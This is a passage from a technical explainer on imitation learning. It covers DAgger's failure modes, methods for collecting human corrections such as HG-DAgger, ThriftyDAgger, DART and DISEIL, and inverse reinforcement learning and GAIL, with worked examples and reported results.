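This information is hard to collect because the system has to observe the true cost, which imitation learning usually can't do, and the expert has to finish the drive to produce one example. DAgger gets T labels from the same episode. Ross and Bagnell suggest training with DAgger first and then using AggreVaTe to refine the result. AggreVaTe is better suited to tasks like the handwriting one, where a program can often compute the cost-to-go quickly.

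AggreVaTe can also overestimate the learner's ability. Suppose a short road runs between two cliffs and a longer one is safe. The expert handles the short road easily, so the expert's cost-to-go is lower there. If no policy in the class can stay on that road, AggreVaTe may still train the learner to take it, even though the class contains a policy that would arrive safely by the longer road.

### Unsafe early rollouts

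The learner first takes control when it has the least data. *DropoutDAgger* (2017) points out that DAgger's switching rule ignores how far the learner's action is from the expert's, so the learner executes even a highly unsafe action with probability 1 − β. At β = 0.5, the learner chooses about 50 of the actions in a 100-step episode.

On a physical machine, this failure shows up as crashes and emergency stops in the first few rounds. In a simulator, it shows up as a dataset full of nearly identical states, such as Mario stuck against an obstacle. *Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments (2012)*, which applied DAgger to a real drone, limited the training data to a "safe" region. The guarantee still holds if the learner can find a policy that stays inside that region. Letting a person take over, or having the expert step in only when the learner seems unsure,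 can also limit the danger, but these methods affect the data too.

### Rounds that do not settle on a good policy

The guarantee covers the best policy in the sequence, but the last one can be much worse. Cheng and Boots (2018), in *Convergence of Value Aggregation for Imitation Learning*, show this with a two-step problem. The state starts at 0, and the policy is a single number x, used as the action at both steps. The first action moves the state to θx, where θ is a fixed property of the system. The cost is the squared difference between the second state and the second action, (θx − x)². The best policy, x = 0, has zero cost, as does the expert, which always chooses an action equal to the current state.

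If the current policy is x_n, the second state is θx_n, and so is the expert's action there. AggreVaTe fits one number to all such targets so far, so the next policy is θ times the average of all the previous ones. Starting from x = 1:

| Round | x at θ = 10 | Cost | x at θ = 0.5 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 81 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 10 | 8,100 | 0.5 | 0.063 |
| 3 | 55 | 245,025 | 0.375 | 0.035 |
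| 4 | 220 | 3,920,400 | 0.313 | 0.024 |

DAgger with a squared loss would also include the first step, where the expert's action is 0. At θ = 10 its policies would be 1, 5, 15 and 35, so it would diverge too. The class contains the optimal policy x = 0, but ε_N is still large because that policy disagrees with the expert in the states that the bad policies reach.

In general, θ measures how strongly a change in the policy shifts the training loss, by changing which states the policy visits, relative to how sharply that loss curves around its minimum. Cheng and Boots prove that if θ is below 1, the policies converge and the last policy's excess loss shrinks at least as fast as N^(2(θ − 1)), which is 1/N at θ = 0.5. If θ is above 1, the last policy has no such guarantee.

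Lee and colleagues restate this result using *dynamic regret*, which compares each policy with the best one for the states of that round. Ordinary regret can be low for a car that follows lanes well on average but is bad at avoiding collisions. Low dynamic regret means that the policies are, on average, close to the best in their class for the states they visit. *On Efficient Online Imitation Learning via Classification* (2022) shows how bounds on either kind of regret translate into bounds on the imitation gap.

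The symptom is a rollout score that fluctuates or worsens as labels accumulate. Lee and colleagues produced it deliberately in simulation, using linear policies. When they raised the force on a cart balancing a pole from 2 to 10, DAgger's score swung sharply between rounds, and a two-legged walker with five times the usual force never learned stably. They estimate θ during training by dividing the distance between the best policies for two consecutive rounds by the distance between the actual policies. This ratio is a lower bound on θ, so a value above 1 is a warning.

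Cheng and Boots analyze two fixes. The first keeps the expert in control for a constant share of the steps, but the share their condition requires is impractical for long tasks. At θ = 2 and T = 100, the expert would need to take more than 99.3% of the actions. The second adds a penalty, with a weight above θ − 1, for disagreeing with the expert on the expert's own states. In ordinary DAgger, by contrast, the demonstrations become a smaller share of the data every round.

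A penalty that is too strong can also do harm. Lee and colleagues automatically increased a general penalty on large policy weights during training. This steadied the cart and the walker, but a simulated hopper traveled a shorter distance on average.

Ross and colleagues return the policy that performs best on validation, while Santana's version of DAgger returns the last one. Choosing the best adds some statistical error because each policy gets only a limited number of test rollouts. Returning the last avoids the selection step but is risky if the scores are still fluctuating. Saving the policy from every round takes few resources and allows the choice to be made at the end.

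### A growing labeling bill

With m rollouts in each of N rounds, the expert supplies about NmT labels, and a growing share of them confirm what the learner already does. At the 32% error rate in the grid example, about one label in three corrected a mistake, but at 2% only one in 50 would. A steep rise in labels per correction suggests that labeling every state is no longer worthwhile. *ASkDAgger* (2025) names the need for continuous teacher input as one of DAgger's main drawbacks, and Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, analyze a version in which the expert provides only one label per rollout.

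Training also takes more computation with each round. If every round trains from scratch on all the data collected so far, 20 rounds of equal size process 210 batches in total, compared with 20 if each round trained only on its new batch.

Labeling is much less of a burden when the expert is a program, which can label every state without tiring. Kakade and Sun describe an off-road racing car whose expert was a planning controller with expensive sensors and plenty of computing power. The learner had to drive using cheap onboard sensors, including a camera. If the expert's sensors detect something that the learner's inputs cannot reveal, any resulting error becomes part of ε_N, and more labels will not remove it.

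## Getting usable corrections from people

Unlike a planning program, a person may give different steering labels depending on whether they are controlling the car. In DAgger, people either label the learner's rollouts without driving or share control of the car with the learner, and both arrangements can degrade the labels.

### Why people label badly when they are not in control

People steer by turning the wheel, seeing how the car responds, and adjusting. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) point out in *HG-DAgger* that DAgger with β = 0 removes this feedback, because the car only carries out the learner's actions. Someone who labels a bend with too much steering never sees the car overshoot, so they have no cue to steer less next time.

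Sharing control restores some feedback, but only intermittently. At each step, DAgger gives the person control with probability β and otherwise lets the learned policy act. With β = 0.5 and ten decisions a second, control changes hands about five times a second. The car responds to the person only some of the time, which feels like a lag in the steering. Kelly and colleagues cite research on remote control and aviation in which people notice small delays, change their behavior to compensate, and overcorrect when they know they have only partial control. A pilot's successive overcorrections can make an aircraft oscillate. A higher β gives the person more control, but at β = 1 DAgger is just behavior cloning.

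DAgger's guarantee concerns agreement with the labels, so bad labels weaken it. Suppose the learner disagrees with the labels on a fraction ε of its own states, and the labels differ from what the person would really do on a fraction δ of those states. The learner can then be wrong on up to ε + δ of its steps, and the bound becomes μ(ε + δ)T. With μ = 1 and T = 100, a δ of 5% can add as many as five lost steps. Random labeling mistakes tend to cancel as the data grow, but consistent ones, such as always steering too hard, do not.

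### Labels compared with ordinary demonstrations

In *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* (Laskey, Chuck and colleagues, 2016), ten students taught a robot arm to push one object clear of a cluster of four. Each student gave 20 demonstrations with a game controller. They then gave 40 more demonstrations and, separately, labeled 40 of the robot's own rollouts in two rounds of DAgger. To label a rollout, they watched it at half speed and used a mouse to show what the robot should have done. Policies trained on all 60 demonstrations succeeded about 60% of the time, compared with about 40% for policies trained on the first 20 demonstrations and the 40 labeled rollouts.

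The labels may have been poor, or the labeled states may have been harder. The robot's mistakes took it to places where it had to back up or turn sharply, which the demonstrations rarely required. To test the labels alone, Laskey and colleagues asked five of the students to drive the robot again and then reproduce their own steering in the labeling interface. The correlation between their steering and their labels was 0.60 for rotating the arm and only 0.22 for extending it. The students had just handled these states themselves, so their difficulty can't explain the mismatch.

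The study does not show how much of the 20-point gap came from each cause, and it tested labels from video rather than shared control. Simulations with a program as the expert give some idea of what happens without human error. On 100 random grid mazes, DAgger beat demonstrations with a linear classifier as the learner, but the two performed equally well with a deep decision tree. With 30% of the labels randomized, both methods needed more data but still reached the expert's performance. A flexible model can therefore tolerate random errors of this kind. Given these results, the same number of extra demonstrations is also a sensible baseline for any correction scheme.

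### Letting the person decide when to take over

HG-DAgger, short for human-gated DAgger, gives the person uninterrupted control during each correction:

1. Train a first policy by behavior cloning.
2. Let the learner drive while the person watches.
3. When the car enters a situation the person considers unsafe, the person takes the wheel, steers back to safety, and returns control.
4. Add only the steps the person drove to the dataset, retrain, and repeat.

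Kelly and colleagues tested this on a two-lane road with a parked car about every 30 meters, in a random lane. HG-DAgger, DAgger and behavior cloning all started from 10,000 recorded labels and received about 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than the other two, as measured by collisions and road departures. DAgger became unstable in the later rounds, as the learner's share of control rose from 15% to 56%. Kelly and colleagues suspect that perceived lag spoiled the labels, but they did not test this. The feedback between a policy and its own data, which Cheng and Boots analyzed, could produce the same symptom.

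Kelly and colleagues also tested the policies on a real car with simulated obstacles. Behavior cloning had one collision and six road departures, DAgger had one of each, and HG-DAgger had none. Behavior cloning and DAgger each drove only about a kilometer, and Kelly and colleagues consider the data too limited to be statistically convincing. The difference between HG-DAgger and DAgger could easily be due to chance.

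HG-DAgger loses part of DAgger's guarantee, which requires labels from all the states the learner visits. Suppose the car starts to drift at step 20, the person takes the wheel at step 35, and the car is back in its lane by step 50. The dataset gains 15 labels that show how to get off the shoulder, but none for the 15 steps of drifting. The learner may therefore get better at recovering but keep drifting. If a drift looks harmless, the person doesn't take over and the dataset gains no labels.

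Someone also has to watch every step to collect the few labels that matter, so counting labels underestimates how much attention the method requires. Kelly and colleagues consider it unsuitable for tasks where people can't recognize danger and react quickly.

### Letting the software decide when to ask

One person can't watch several robots closely at once. *Robot-gated* methods leave the decision to software, which calls the person only when the learner seems to need help. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, base this decision on two signals, novelty and risk:

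1. Train several copies of the policy on different random samples of the demonstrations. The variance of their actions in a state measures its novelty.
2. Train another model to estimate the chance that the learner will complete the task from a given state, with later success counting for less. One minus this estimate is the risk.
3. Set a budget, such as 1% of steps. Call the person when either signal exceeds the level that only 1% of previously visited states exceeded.
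4. Let the person drive until the learner's action is close to theirs and the risk is below its median.
5. Add the steps the person drove to the dataset, retrain, and repeat.

Each signal has its own 1% threshold, so together they can trigger calls on nearly 2% of steps. In the main experiment, novelty triggered calls on 1.15% of steps and risk on 0.79%.

Risk matters because some familiar states leave little room for error. In the test task, a simulated robot picks up a ring and threads it over a cylinder. Every successful demonstration includes the ring reaching the cylinder, so that state isn't novel, but a small error there can wedge the ring against the side. The table compares ThriftyDAgger with other methods on this task. SafeDAgger calls the person when it predicts that the learner's action will differ greatly from the person's, and LazyDAgger does the same but keeps the person in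 control for longer. The middle columns give averages over successful training episodes.

| Method | Takeovers per episode | Steps the person drove | Successes without help, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | – | – | 24 |
| SafeDAgger | 3.89 | 19.8 | 24 |
| LazyDAgger | 1.46 | 13.2 | 48 |
| HG-DAgger | 1.49 | 20.3 | 57 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 0.88 | 43.6 | 73 |
| ThriftyDAgger without risk | 0.99 | 7.8 | 49 |
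| ThriftyDAgger without novelty | 0.79 | 35.1 | 49 |

ThriftyDAgger may have done better than HG-DAgger partly because the person controlled more than twice as many steps per episode. That can't be the whole explanation, because the version without novelty also used more human steps than HG-DAgger and did worse. On a second task, in which a surgical robot routed a cable around pegs, ThriftyDAgger succeeded in 12 of 15 trials and HG-DAgger in 10, too small a difference to show which method is better.

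ThriftyDAgger showed its clearest benefit when ten people each supervised three simulated robots. The robots completed 9.2 tasks on average, compared with 5.1 under HG-DAgger, and people controlled them for slightly fewer steps (179 against 198). People also played a memory card game between requests for help, but with HG-DAgger they had to skip the game to watch all three robots.

A gate also weakens DAgger's guarantee, because a confident mistake in a familiar state doesn't trigger a call to the expert and so gets no label. Suppose the learner errs on 2% of its steps and the gate catches nine in ten of those errors. If retraining fixed every error the gate caught and changed nothing else, an error rate of 0.2% would remain, and further rounds would not reduce it. Over 100 steps, the learner would then lose at most 0.2 steps when μ is 1 but up to 20 when μ is 100.

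*ASkDAgger* estimates how many failures the gate misses by also calling the person at random, with probability p, when the learner is confident. It then adjusts the gate's threshold until the share of failures for which the person is called, known as the *sensitivity*, reaches a target set by the user. If the gate alone has sensitivity s, the total is s + p(1 − s), because the random calls catch a share p of the failures the gate misses. With p = 20%, a gate that catches 87.5% of failures gives a total of 90%, so one failure in ten is still missed.

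The method also makes each answer easier to give. The robot shows its planned action, such as which bolt it will pick up and where it will insert the bolt. The person can approve the plan, replace it, or relabel it as the right action for a different command. If the robot plans to pick up a yellow bolt when the command was for a red one, the plan can become a demonstration for yellow bolts. On simulated tabletop tasks, ASkDAgger performed at least as well as ThriftyDAgger and SafeDAgger, and people had to specify far fewer actions by hand. The method suits occasional decisions like these, because a person could not approve ten steering angles a second.

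### Adding noise to the demonstrations

Another way to record recoveries is to disturb the expert. Laskey, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *DART*, do this without ever putting the learner in control during data collection:

1. Record demonstrations and train a policy on them.
2. Measure how the policy's actions differ from the expert's on those demonstrations.
3. Record more demonstrations while software adds random noise to the expert's commands. The noise follows the pattern of the policy's errors, scaled to the error expected after training.
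4. Store the actions the expert intended, without the noise, and retrain on all the data.

Suppose the policy's steering is typically off by 2 degrees. If the user triples the variance to allow for larger errors on the road, the noise has a standard deviation of about 3.5 degrees. The car wanders a little, and the recordings show how the person keeps steering it back.

In four simulated walking and running tasks with a program as the expert, DART matched DAgger's performance. On the hardest task, which used a humanoid, DART's noise lowered the expert's reward during data collection by only 5%, while DAgger ran policies that earned 80% less than the expert. Noise that did not match the pattern of the policy's errors did poorly.

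Laskey and colleagues also had four people teach a real robot to reach a mustard bottle behind other objects in a cupboard. With 40 demonstrations per policy, behavior cloning succeeded in 49% of trials. DART succeeded in 79% with three times the noise variance and 72% with six times. They suggest that the stronger noise may have been too much for the people, but the two DART results are close enough that the difference could be chance.

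DART's guarantee is much weaker than DAgger's. It bounds the difference between the learner's total loss on its own states and on the noisy expert's states by T√(D/2), where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the learner's episodes differ in probability from the noisy expert's. Without noise, D is infinite as soon as the learner does something that a deterministic expert never would. Noise can make D finite, but D may still be large. Suppose the learner's and the noisy expert's steering are normally distributed with the same spread, and the learner's average action is always one standard deviation from the expert's. Each step then adds ½ to D, so over 100 steps D is 50 and the bound is 500, although the total loss can't exceed 100.

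Independent noise also differs from a learner's typical errors. Random nudges to the left and right mostly cancel out, whereas a learner that always steers slightly left can end up much farther from the lane than the noisy expert ever went. The analysis also assumes that the noise does not change how the expert drives, which may not hold for people, given Kelly and colleagues' point about sensitivity to feedback.

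Wang and Kantor (2026), in *Policy-Calibrated DAgger*, avoid disturbing the person by collecting takeovers as in HG-DAgger and adding the noise afterward. Their policy is a diffusion model, which produces an action by gradually removing noise from a random starting point. They add some noise to a recorded expert action and use the policy to remove it, which produces a blend of the expert's action and the policy's. They run blends of different strengths in a simulator to estimate how far the policy alone would stray. The software then creates states about that far from the recorded takeovers, and a simple controller computes a smooth path back. As with Pomerleau's shifted road images, this works only where engineers can compute the right recovery themselves. A short path back could run through an obstacle, for example.

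In simulation, with a motion planner as the expert, HG-DAgger raised the success rate of a three-jointed arm reaching through clutter from 68.0% to 87.3% over five rounds. Adding noise improved on HG-DAgger by 2.8 points on average. The best amount of noise fell as the policy improved, so a level chosen in the first round can be too high by the fourth.

### Choosing which failures to correct

A takeover or a gate determines when the person steps in. It usually also determines which failure the person corrects and where the correction starts, because the person begins wherever the robot is. *DISEIL* (Khanal, A V and Rana, 2026) instead chooses the failure and the starting point deliberately.

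In each round, the software runs the policy from new starting positions and marks the start of each failure as the first of several consecutive steps with high loss. It groups the failures by the object's position and angle, its distance from the gripper, and how far into the episode the failure began. It picks one of the largest groups, favoring severe failures and types that have not been corrected recently. A language model then writes a request for a demonstration from a particular starting position, and a separate check rejects positions that the robot can't reach or that the policy already handles.

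Grouping failures by type keeps a common one from using up the correction budget. Suppose 3 of 20 failures involve a stuck door handle. If a person corrects five failures picked at random, with repeats possible, there is a 44% chance (0.85⁵) that none of them involves the handle. DISEIL may also start with a more common failure, but its memory of past corrections shifts it toward other types as the large groups shrink.

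DISEIL had the highest average success rate after 20 demonstrations in all ten settings (five simulated tasks, each with two kinds of input), with one tie. Its average lead over the best alternative was 2.8 points. In the three settings with varied budgets, the lead was 9.07 points with 10 demonstrations and 2.87 with 20, so choosing which failure to correct matters most when demonstrations are scarce. When the researchers replaced the grouping with a rule that always corrected the failure with the highest loss, success fell by 4.37 points, more than for any other change. That comparison used only one run in each of three settings. If the result holds up, a team could get much of the benefit by sorting failures by hand, without the language models.

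The experts were mostly programs, and the grouping relied on exact positions from the simulator. Khanal and colleagues also counted demonstrations rather than measuring the expert's time. Their demonstrations start earlier in the episode than a typical takeover, so each one may take longer.

### Signs that corrections are going wrong

Takeovers should become rarer as the learner improves. In Kelly and colleagues' driving experiment, the final round of HG-DAgger produced fewer labels because the learner seldom needed help. If takeovers per kilometer rise instead, the policy may be getting worse, the person may have become more cautious, or the roads may be harder. Testing each round's policy from the same starting points, without human help, separates these explanations. The rate at which ThriftyDAgger calls for help can't serve as a warning, because the algorithm adjusts its thresholds to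 keep that rate near the budget however good the learner is.

An easy way to measure disagreement between labels is to have a person label the same 200 states twice. If every label is either "left" or "right" and each is wrong independently 5% of the time, the two passes will disagree on about 9.5% of states. Consistent errors don't show up in this test, but the person can find them by driving a few episodes and then labeling them from video, as the students in the robot-arm study did. If the labels match the driving poorly, takeovers or noisy demonstrations are a better use of that person's time.

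Late corrections are harder to spot because each one can look like a good recovery. Typical signs are takeovers that begin with hard braking, or a failure that keeps returning after several rounds of correction. Wang and Kantor saw an extreme case with a simulated arm that had to reach an engine lever through a narrow space. Most failures were collisions within the first second, which left little time for a takeover. After two rounds of HG-DAgger, the success rate was 58%, the same as with behavior cloning. In a simulator, the remedy is to rewind to before the mistake and let the expert take over there. On a real robot, someone has to set up the scene again and demonstrate from an earlier position.

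## Learning from recorded demonstrations with GAIL and inverse reinforcement learning

Any correction takes an expert's time, and sometimes only the recordings are available. Even recordings without recoveries show how much time the driver spent on the shoulder, and engineers can measure this in the learner's rollouts too. IRL and GAIL adjust a reward until a learner trained on it matches the driver on such measurements.

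### Matching average features

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe each state by k hand-chosen *features*, numbers between 0 and 1 such as whether the car is in the middle lane or has just hit something. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of these features with unknown weights w. Write F(π) for the feature totals that policy π collects in an average episode. The return is then J(π) = w · F(π). If the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1,

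|J(π_E) − J(π)| = |w · (F(π_E) − F(π))| ≤ ‖F(π_E) − F(π)‖.

A learner whose totals are close to the expert's therefore earns nearly the same return, whatever the weights are. Suppose that over 100 steps the expert spends an average of 99 in the lane and 1 on the shoulder, while the learner spends an average of 90 and 10. The distance between (99, 1) and (90, 10) is 12.7, so the imitation gap is at most 12.7. With weights of 0.5 for the lane and −0.5 for the shoulder, the gap is 9.

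The algorithm closes this distance in a loop:

1. Start with any policy and estimate its feature totals from rollouts.
2. Find the weights, as a vector of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy so far by the largest margin.
3. Stop if that margin is at most ε.
4. Use reinforcement learning (trial and error aimed at a higher return) to find the best policy for these weights. Estimate its feature totals and go back to step 2.

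If the first policy gets stuck on the shoulder, step 2 gives the shoulder a negative weight, and the next policy avoids it. That policy might do so by parking in the lane. In that case, the next weights favor speed, provided the designer included speed as a feature.

The loop produces a collection of policies, at least one of which comes within ε of the expert's return under the true reward. A person can test them and pick one, or the system can draw one at random before each episode, with probabilities that bring the average totals close to the expert's. The weights may be wrong, but Abbeel and Ng stress that their guarantee depends only on matching the totals, not on recovering the true reward.

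The number of demonstrations the guarantee requires depends on the number of features, not the number of states, but this number is very pessimistic. For 10 features, a gap of 5% of the largest possible return, and 95% confidence, the formula gives about 48,000 demonstrations.

### Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning

Feature matching does not determine a unique reward or policy. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, including the expert's. A learner that spends one step on the shoulder in every drive also averages the same time there as one that spends 100 steps there in one drive out of 100.

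Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider all the probability distributions over paths that match the expert's feature totals, and choose the one with the highest entropy, which is the most random. If actions have predictable results, the chosen distribution is

P(path) = exp(θ · f_path) / Z,

where f_path holds the feature totals of the path, θ holds the reward weights, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and one extra unit of reward makes a path about 2.7 times as likely. The model can therefore accommodate a driver who sometimes takes a slightly worse route. If actions have random results, the formula is only an approximation.

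Training raises the probability of the recorded paths. The gradient for each weight is the expert's total for that feature minus the model's. If the recordings have 1 shoulder step per drive and the model predicts 10, the gradient for the shoulder weight is −9, so the weight falls. Training stops when the totals match, so the feature-matching guarantee still holds.

Applying the exponential rule to whole paths also gives equally good routes equal probability. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share their first road. The maximum-entropy model gives each route a probability of one third, while a model that applies the rule at each junction gives the separate route 50% and the other two 25% each.

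Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles. They trained it on about 1,850 trips and predicted the routes of 7,403 others from their start and end points. On average, the predicted route shared 78.8% of its distance with the real one. The best competing model reached 77.7%, and choosing the fastest route reached 72.4%. The method's lead over the other learned models is statistically significant but small.

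The taxi model used a known road map and 22 hand-designed features, so a computer could work out the likely routes for each new set of weights without anyone driving. A walking robot usually has no equivalent map, and it is hard to know which features of its gait matter.

### Occupancy measures and GAIL's objective

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, remove the need for hand-made features by matching the *occupancy measure*. The occupancy measure ρ_π(s, a) is the expected number of times that policy π visits state s and takes action a there, with later steps counted for less so that the total stays finite when episodes run forever. The return under any reward r is the sum of ρ_π(s, a) · r(s, a) over all states and actions. If two policies have the same occupancy measure, they have the same average for every possible feature.

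Ho and Ermon prove that if IRL may choose any reward at all, reinforcement learning on the result reproduces the expert's occupancy measure exactly. The rewards behave like prices in this proof, rising for state-action pairs the learner visits too seldom and falling for those it visits too often. But a finite set of recordings omits most pairs, and an exact match would forbid all of them. GAIL therefore uses a softer measure of mismatch, which comes from a classifier called the *discriminator*:

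min over π, max over D of E_π[log D(s, a)] + E_πE[log(1 − D(s, a))] − λH(π).

D(s, a) is the discriminator's estimated probability that a state-action pair came from the learner rather than the expert. (Many later papers define D the other way around.) H(π) is the policy's entropy, and λ is its weight, which Ho and Ermon set to zero on all tasks but one. For a fixed policy, the best discriminator is D = ρ_π / (ρ_π + ρ_E). Substituting it turns the first two terms into the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the occupancy measures ρ_π and ρ_E, up to a constant. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026), a study of multi-agent imitation, uses the same formulation.

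If the learner matched the expert perfectly, D would be ½ everywhere, and GAIL's final reward would be the same for every state-action pair, so it would not favor any action over another. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), a survey, does not classify GAIL fully as IRL because GAIL does not recover the reward function. Recovering a reward that still works after the environment changes requires a different design.

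### One training iteration

Each iteration of GAIL has four steps:

1. Run the current policy and record the states and actions.
2. Adjust the discriminator by one gradient step, so that D rises on the learner's pairs and falls on the expert's.
3. Give every pair in the new rollouts the reward −log D(s, a), and add up the rewards from each step onward.
4. Change the policy to make actions with high sums more likely, but limit how far it can move in one step.

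Suppose the recordings and the new rollouts contain 1,000 steps each, and the discriminator has reached its best values for them:

| State and action | Expert's steps | Learner's steps | D | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In lane, drive on | 980 | 700 | 0.42 | 0.88 |
| On shoulder, steer back | 15 | 20 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| On shoulder, drive on | 5 | 280 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

A car on the shoulder with ten steps left earns about 0.2 in total if it drives on. If it steers back in one step and then stays in the lane, it earns 0.56 + 9 × 0.88, or about 8.5. Step 4 therefore makes steering back more likely.

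The same reasoning applies to states that are missing from the recordings. In a field that the driver never entered, D is close to 1 and the reward is close to 0 for every action, so the immediate reward doesn't indicate which way to turn. But if the car happens to turn toward the road and reaches the lane after three steps, it earns a total reward of about 6.1 over the remaining seven. Staying in the field earns almost nothing, so the policy can learn from rollouts which actions lead out of it. As Ho and Ermon note, GAIL has to find these actions by random exploration, whereas an expert could supply them directly.

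### The original results

Ho and Ermon used reinforcement learning to train experts on nine simulated control tasks, then sampled demonstrations from the experts. The table shows average returns on seven of the tasks for the smallest and largest numbers of demonstrations that Ho and Ermon tried. "Practice" is the total number of steps in GAIL's training rollouts.

| Task | Practice, million steps | Expert | Demonstrations | Behavior cloning | GAIL |
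|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 1.5 | 200 | 1 | 72 | 200 |
| | | | 10 | 177 | 200 |
| Reacher | 10 | −4.1 | 4 | −11.0 | −67.2 |
| | | | 18 | −4.8 | −8.3 |
| HalfCheetah | 25 | 4,463 | 4 | −494 | 4,516 |
| | | | 25 | 3,719 | 4,840 |
| Hopper | 25 | 3,571 | 4 | 51 | 3,614 |
| | | | 25 | 3,384 | 3,561 |
| Walker | 25 | 6,717 | 4 | 32 | 4,878 |
| | | | 25 | 1,599 | 6,832 |
| Ant | 25 | 4,228 | 4 | 1,612 | 3,187 |
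| | | | 25 | 3,236 | 4,133 |
| Humanoid | 75 | 9,575 | 80 | 1,397 | 10,201 |
| | | | 240 | 5,661 | 10,362 |

On the two remaining tasks, Acrobot and Mountain Car, GAIL performed nearly as well as the expert with a single demonstration. Reacher, in which a two-jointed arm moves to a target, is the exception. Cloning beat GAIL on Reacher with both 4 and 18 demonstrations, although an entropy bonus brought GAIL close to cloning with 18.

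In the same experiments, feature matching with hand-made features did as well as GAIL on Hopper, but on Ant with 4 demonstrations it scored −2,053, far below a random policy's −70. Its guarantee covers only rewards that the chosen features can express.

GAIL needed few demonstrations but a great deal of practice. At ten decisions a second, 25 million steps of practice would take 29 days of nonstop driving. Ho and Ermon report that their experts had needed a comparable amount to learn from the true reward, so using recordings removed the need to write a reward but did not reduce practice much.

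The comparison with cloning is weaker evidence for GAIL than it looks, because Spencer and colleagues' better-trained clones came close to the expert on several of these tasks. In the GAIL experiments, the Walker clone scored 5,947 with 11 demonstrations but only 1,264 with 18. More data should not lower the score that much, so the baseline was probably badly trained. It also had little training data. Each demonstration contained only about 50 state-action pairs, and holding out 30% for validation left about 140 training examples from four demonstrations. Four complete runs would provide far more. The results support GAIL most strongly when data are very scarce and on Humanoid, where the clone never reached 60% of the expert's return.

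### A larger comparison of design choices

In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) trained more than 500,000 agents to find out which details of adversarial imitation methods affect performance. Five of their ten tasks used simulated walkers and runners, and the other five used a robot hand that turned a pen, opened a door or hammered a nail. Each task had 11 demonstrations, from which they kept only every 20th step to make the task harder. They chose settings at random and compared options by the 95th percentile of the scores, which is roughly the best score a team could expect from trying 13 random combinations.

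Reinforcement learning methods that reuse old rollouts needed much less practice than PPO, which mostly learns from fresh ones. Rescaling the inputs often mattered more than the choice of reward formula or learning algorithm, but it helped on some tasks and hurt on others. Starting GAIL from a cloned policy gained very little in most of Orsini and colleagues' tasks, because the discriminator starts out untrained and its first rewards quickly spoil the policy. Ho and Ermon had expected this starting point to speed up GAIL considerably.

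Orsini and colleagues got excellent results on HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Ant without explicitly regularizing the discriminator. Behavioral cloning also does reasonably well on these four tasks, so Humanoid and the robot-hand tasks are a better test of the designs.

### Unstable training

The policy and the discriminator train against each other, so the reward changes between iterations. The learned return may rise only because the discriminator has got worse. Engineers need another measure of progress, such as a task score or a comparison of the averages of a few features in the rollouts and the recordings.

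The discriminator can also become too accurate. If D is 0.999 for everything the learner does, every reward is about 0.001, and the policy gets almost no indication of which actions were better. When this happens, the discriminator classifies nearly every state-action pair correctly while the rollouts stop improving.

When the discriminator had no regularization inside the network, Orsini and colleagues got the best results with a discriminator learning rate 100 to 300 times lower than the policy's. Spectral normalization, which limits how sharply the discriminator's output can change with its input, was the best regularizer overall. Dropout and weight decay, both standard in supervised learning, did nearly as well.

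### Discriminators that use irrelevant details

A discriminator can use any difference between recordings and rollouts, even one unrelated to the task. If all the recorded drives took place in sunshine and the simulator's sky is gray, the discriminator can identify rollouts by brightness alone. D is then near 1 on every rollout, and no change in steering can lower it.

Human demonstrations contain many such details. People pause to think, and in the robot-hand recordings they decided when the task was finished, whereas the learner's episodes always lasted 200 steps. The learner had to make similar movements at a different speed, so the discriminator could identify it by its actions even when it performed the task well. Orsini and colleagues suspect that this is why hiding the actions from the discriminator helped with human data. Human data also worked better with smaller discriminators,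 lower learning rates and more regularization, which suggests that the larger networks were fitting human quirks.

The best reward formula also depended on whether the demonstrations came from humans or trained programs. GAIL's formula worked best with human data, while the formula from AIRL (adversarial inverse reinforcement learning), log(1 − D) − log D, worked best with data from trained programs. In theory, AIRL's formula puts an infinite penalty on visiting a state the expert never visits, while GAIL's penalty is always finite. A finite penalty may be better when the learner can't match the expert exactly, but the human data covered only two tasks.

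One check that takes little compute is to train a small classifier on each suspicious input alone. If the classifier can separate recordings from rollouts using only image brightness or the time since the last movement, that input should not go to the discriminator.

### Rewards biased by episode length

GAIL's reward, −log D, is always positive, so longer episodes earn more. Suppose the task is to park, and the expert finishes in 100 steps. A learner that matches the expert perfectly has D = 0.5 and earns 0.69 per step, or 69 in total. A learner that circles the parking lot for 1,000 steps with D = 0.9 earns only 0.105 per step but 105 in total, so the learned reward favors circling over parking.

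The reward log(1 − D) is always negative, so it creates the opposite bias, toward ending episodes early. The perfect parker gets −69, while a car that crashes after 10 steps at D = 0.9 gets −23. AIRL's reward can be positive or negative, which reduces the bias but does not remove it.

The usual fix treats an episode that has ended as if it continued in an *absorbing state* where nothing happens. The discriminator scores this state too, so a learner that parks on time keeps collecting the reward for being where the expert would be. Orsini and colleagues tested this fix on five tasks in which episodes end early if the robot falls or drops the pen, so longer episodes tend to mean better behavior. Without the absorbing state, −log D did much better than the other formulas. With it, the advantage disappeared, which means much of its earlier success had come from a bonus for keeping the episode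 going rather than from imitation.

These tasks include Hopper, Walker, Ant and Humanoid, and the original GAIL experiments used −log D, so some of GAIL's lead on them may come from the same bonus. The bonus can't explain GAIL's result on HalfCheetah, where episodes have a fixed length and GAIL matched the expert from four thinned demonstrations.

### The cost of searching

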